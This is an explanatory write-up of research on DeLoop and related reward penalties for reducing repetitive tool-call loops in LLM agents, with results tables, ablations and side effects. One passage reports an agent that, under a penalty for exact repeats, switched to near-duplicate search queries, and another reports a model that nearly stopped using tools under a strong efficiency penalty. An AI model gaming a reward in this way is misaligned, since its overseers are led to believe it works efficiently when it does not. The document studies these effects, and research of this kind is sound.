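At points where the original Qwen3-8B had looped, DeLoop training lowered the share of greedy choices that repeated the looping call from 15.6% to 6.0%. The share that made the recorded loop-breaking call barely changed, from 20.8% to 19.2%, while the share that submitted a final answer rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. DeLoop seems to train the model more to avoid the loop than to make the recorded call that had broken it.

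### Results on CodeGym

The researchers trained five models, each on pairs from its own runs, and loops became much rarer in all five. Each arrow points from the value before training to the value after.

| Model | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
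| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

Shorter runs give an agent fewer chances to loop, but they don't explain the whole drop. In Qwen3-8B's runs, training cut looping actions from 22.3% to 4.1% of steps 6 to 10. It helped less in the longest runs, where looping actions fell only from 42.8% to 25.7% of steps 16 to 20.

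After training, the share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made also fell, from 69.8% to 13.6%. The duplicate blocker could not produce this change. The model's scores on general tests of coding and instruction-following stayed about the same.

All of these figures come from the team that developed DeLoop, and no independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

### Which parts of the method matter?

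To find out, the researchers changed one part of the method at a time, using Qwen3-8B and the same CodeGym tasks.

| Training | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% |
| Penalty for looping actions in reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DeLoop with an added reward for imitating the preferred action | 27.0% | 21.3% |
| Imitation of the preferred action alone | 37.7% | 21.3% |

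Most of the reduction in looping comes from training the model against the rejected action. A model trained only to imitate the preferred actions still looped in 37.7% of runs. Adding some imitation to DPO made the preferred actions far more probable, but it also made the looping actions more probable, and the loop rate rose to 27.0%. One reason may be that the preferred and rejected responses share much of their text, such as the format of a tool call, so training that makes one more probable tends to make the other more probable too.

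The preferred action also matters. When Chen and colleagues kept the rejected actions but replaced each preferred action with a random one from the same history, the loop rate was 41.9%. When they instead used the preferred action from an unrelated pair, the rate was 36.1%.

In another test, preference training on the agent's own runs reduced looping only when the training pairs used labels marking which actions were loops. On a separate set of 128 tasks, the untrained model had a loop rate of 66.1%. The rate was 69.5% after training on randomly chosen pairs of actions, and 9.4% after about the same number of updates on 1,003 real loop pairs.

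Unlikelihood training and DITTO also push down the probability of repeated text, but they have no counterpart to the agent's own later action.

### Penalties for redundant calls

Reinforcement learning can penalize looping without paired examples. Chen and colleagues used GRPO and subtracted reward for each looping action as the agent took it, which cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 15.0%. A single reward at the end of each run, based on whether it contained loops, left the rate at 47.3%, probably because it did not show which steps were at fault. Rewarding the agent for matching a known correct action left the rate at 52.7%. With that reward, only 2.7% of groups contained runs with different rewards, so nearly all advantages were zero.

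Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, build the cost of repetition into a reward for efficient tool use. Before training, another model estimates how many calls each task needs ($B$) and what evidence the agent should find. If the agent makes $S$ calls, of which $D$ repeat an earlier one, and finds a share $C$ of the evidence, its cost is

$$u=\frac{S+D}{B}+(1-C)$$

so a repeated call counts twice. A successful run then earns

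$$1+0.5\tanh\bigl(\gamma(1-u)\bigr)$$

where $\gamma$ is higher when the user asks for low effort. Suppose a task needs five calls and the agent makes seven, including two repeats, and finds all the evidence. Its cost is 9/5, or 1.8, and with $\gamma=1$ it earns 0.67 instead of the 1 it would have earned with five different calls. A failed run always earns less than a successful one, however few calls it makes.

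The researchers tested the method on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. Before training, 17.6% of runs by Qwen3.5-9B ended in a repetition loop. After training, at the low-effort setting, average calls per question fell from 8.3 to 3.4, and the success rate was almost the same (40.2% and 39.8%). A third of the reduction in calls came from eliminating the loops that ended runs. The 27-billion-parameter model made about half as many calls as before, and its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%.

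Penalties can also remove calls the agent needs. A model used to review the 9B runs classified 21% of the calls that training eliminated as necessary. On four sets of simpler questions, the trained 9B model solved fewer than the original. On one of them, 2Wiki, success at the low-effort setting fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

A more extreme failure occurred with a rival method, OTC-PO, which judges efficiency against the shortest correct run in each group. When Ye and colleagues used it to train the 27B model, tool calls fell to 0.01 per run after 300 steps. This prevents loops of tool calls, but only because the model has almost stopped using tools. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can have this effect. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) leaves room for exploration by penalizing only calls beyond a margin, so a task that needs four calls allows six before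 the penalty begins.

A penalty for exact repeats might also teach an agent to replace them with near-duplicates. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports that an agent for reading scientific papers made fewer identical calls as training went on, but often kept using the same search tool with a different query. This is an improvement only if the new query finds something new; otherwise the agent is in a semantic loop. DeLoop did not cause this substitution in Qwen3-8B, where near-duplicates fell from 34.3% to 19.0% of actions.

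### Weaker results on other tasks

To test the method more widely, Chen and colleagues trained a second version of Qwen3-8B, DeLoop-Mix, on the 8,000 CodeGym pairs and another 4,635 from household games and terminal tasks. Each environment below has its own repeat detector, so loop rates are comparable only within a row.

| Tasks | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld household games | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
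| The same games in another harness | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

The clearest disappointment is ScienceWorld, where the trained agent still looped in 83.5% of runs and solved fewer tasks than before, although successes were so rare that the drop may be due to chance. In the second household row, the loop rate fell by only 5.5 points, which is surprising because the training data included runs from that harness on other games.

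The method transferred well to web research. On BrowseComp-Plus, DeLoop-Mix cut the loop rate from 22.4% to 1.2% with the same accuracy, and even the version trained only on CodeGym cut it to 6.4%. In household games, training Qwen3-32B only on CodeGym reduced its loop rate somewhat, from 64.9% to 54.5%, and raised the share of games it solved from 33.6% to 42.5%.

The agent's skill at the task may explain part of this pattern. Qwen3-8B solved almost none of the ScienceWorld and AppWorld tasks before training. An agent that rarely knows what to do next has few good alternatives to repeating a step, and it seldom breaks a loop in a way that gives a useful training pair.

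### Why did success barely change at 8B?

Training eliminated nine tenths of Qwen3-8B's looping runs but raised its success rate by only 0.8 points, which suggests that loops did not cause many of its failures. The model probably loops in most cases because it cannot find the next step. After training discourages repetition, it probably still cannot find that step, so it submits an answer instead.

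Training with a higher learning rate cut loops to 0.7% of runs and shortened the average run to 1.6 steps, but the model still solved 19.3% of tasks. Many of the tasks it can solve apparently need only a step or two, and it fails most other tasks whether it loops or not.

Success also rose in one test where loops did not fall. After training only on the pairs from household games and terminal tasks, Qwen3-8B still had a loop rate of 55.3% on CodeGym, but it solved 31.3% of tasks, more than with DeLoop. With DeLoop-Mix, it solved 30.3% and had a loop rate of 10.1%. DeLoop-Mix's gain in success over the untrained model may therefore have little to do with looping less.

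Even in larger models, the gains are hard to explain by fewer loops alone. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 2,331 pairs from its own runs, it solved 52.3% of tasks. When they trained it on 8,000 pairs from Qwen3-8B instead, its loop rate fell to 9.3%, lower than with its own pairs, but it solved only 44.3% of tasks, slightly fewer than before training. The stronger model's own recoveries may have been better examples to learn from, though the number of pairs also differed.

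Loops may still harm Qwen3-8B's performance. Training could have helped some runs succeed by ending their loops, while causing about as many others to fail by making the agent answer too soon.

### Can training suppress useful repeats?

DeLoop also suppresses useful repetition, though less than it suppresses loops. In Qwen3-8B's CodeGym runs, it lowered looping actions from 24.9% to 2.5% of steps, and useful repeats, meaning repeated calls that returned something new, from 10.6% to 5.8%. Because the runs also became much shorter, useful repeats per run fell more sharply, from about 1.6 to 0.3.

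Testing the models at fixed points removes the effect of run length. Where trying a call again was reasonable, training lowered the share of samples that reissued it from 51.7% to 36.1%. Where the untrained model had looped, the share fell from 16.5% to 8.3%. The trained model still reissues calls more often when a retry is reasonable, but it does so less often than the untrained model in both situations.

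The DeLoop model has also become reluctant to make calls that it has only considered. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a note stating that the agent had proposed a call but not run it. The note made no difference to the untrained model, but it lowered the DeLoop model's chance of making the call for the first time from 61.4% to 41.0%, and DeLoop-Mix's from 57.3% to 24.4%. If this carries over to ordinary use, a harness that keeps a list of planned steps in the agent's context could discourage the agent from carrying them out.

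CodeGym's tools respond at once, so it gives little indication of how a trained agent would handle waiting. In a terminal, DeLoop could pair an unchanged status check with the agent's next action and teach the agent to give up on builds that only needed more time. Developers could avoid this by leaving polling tools out of the training pairs, as OpenClaw exempts them from its loop detector.
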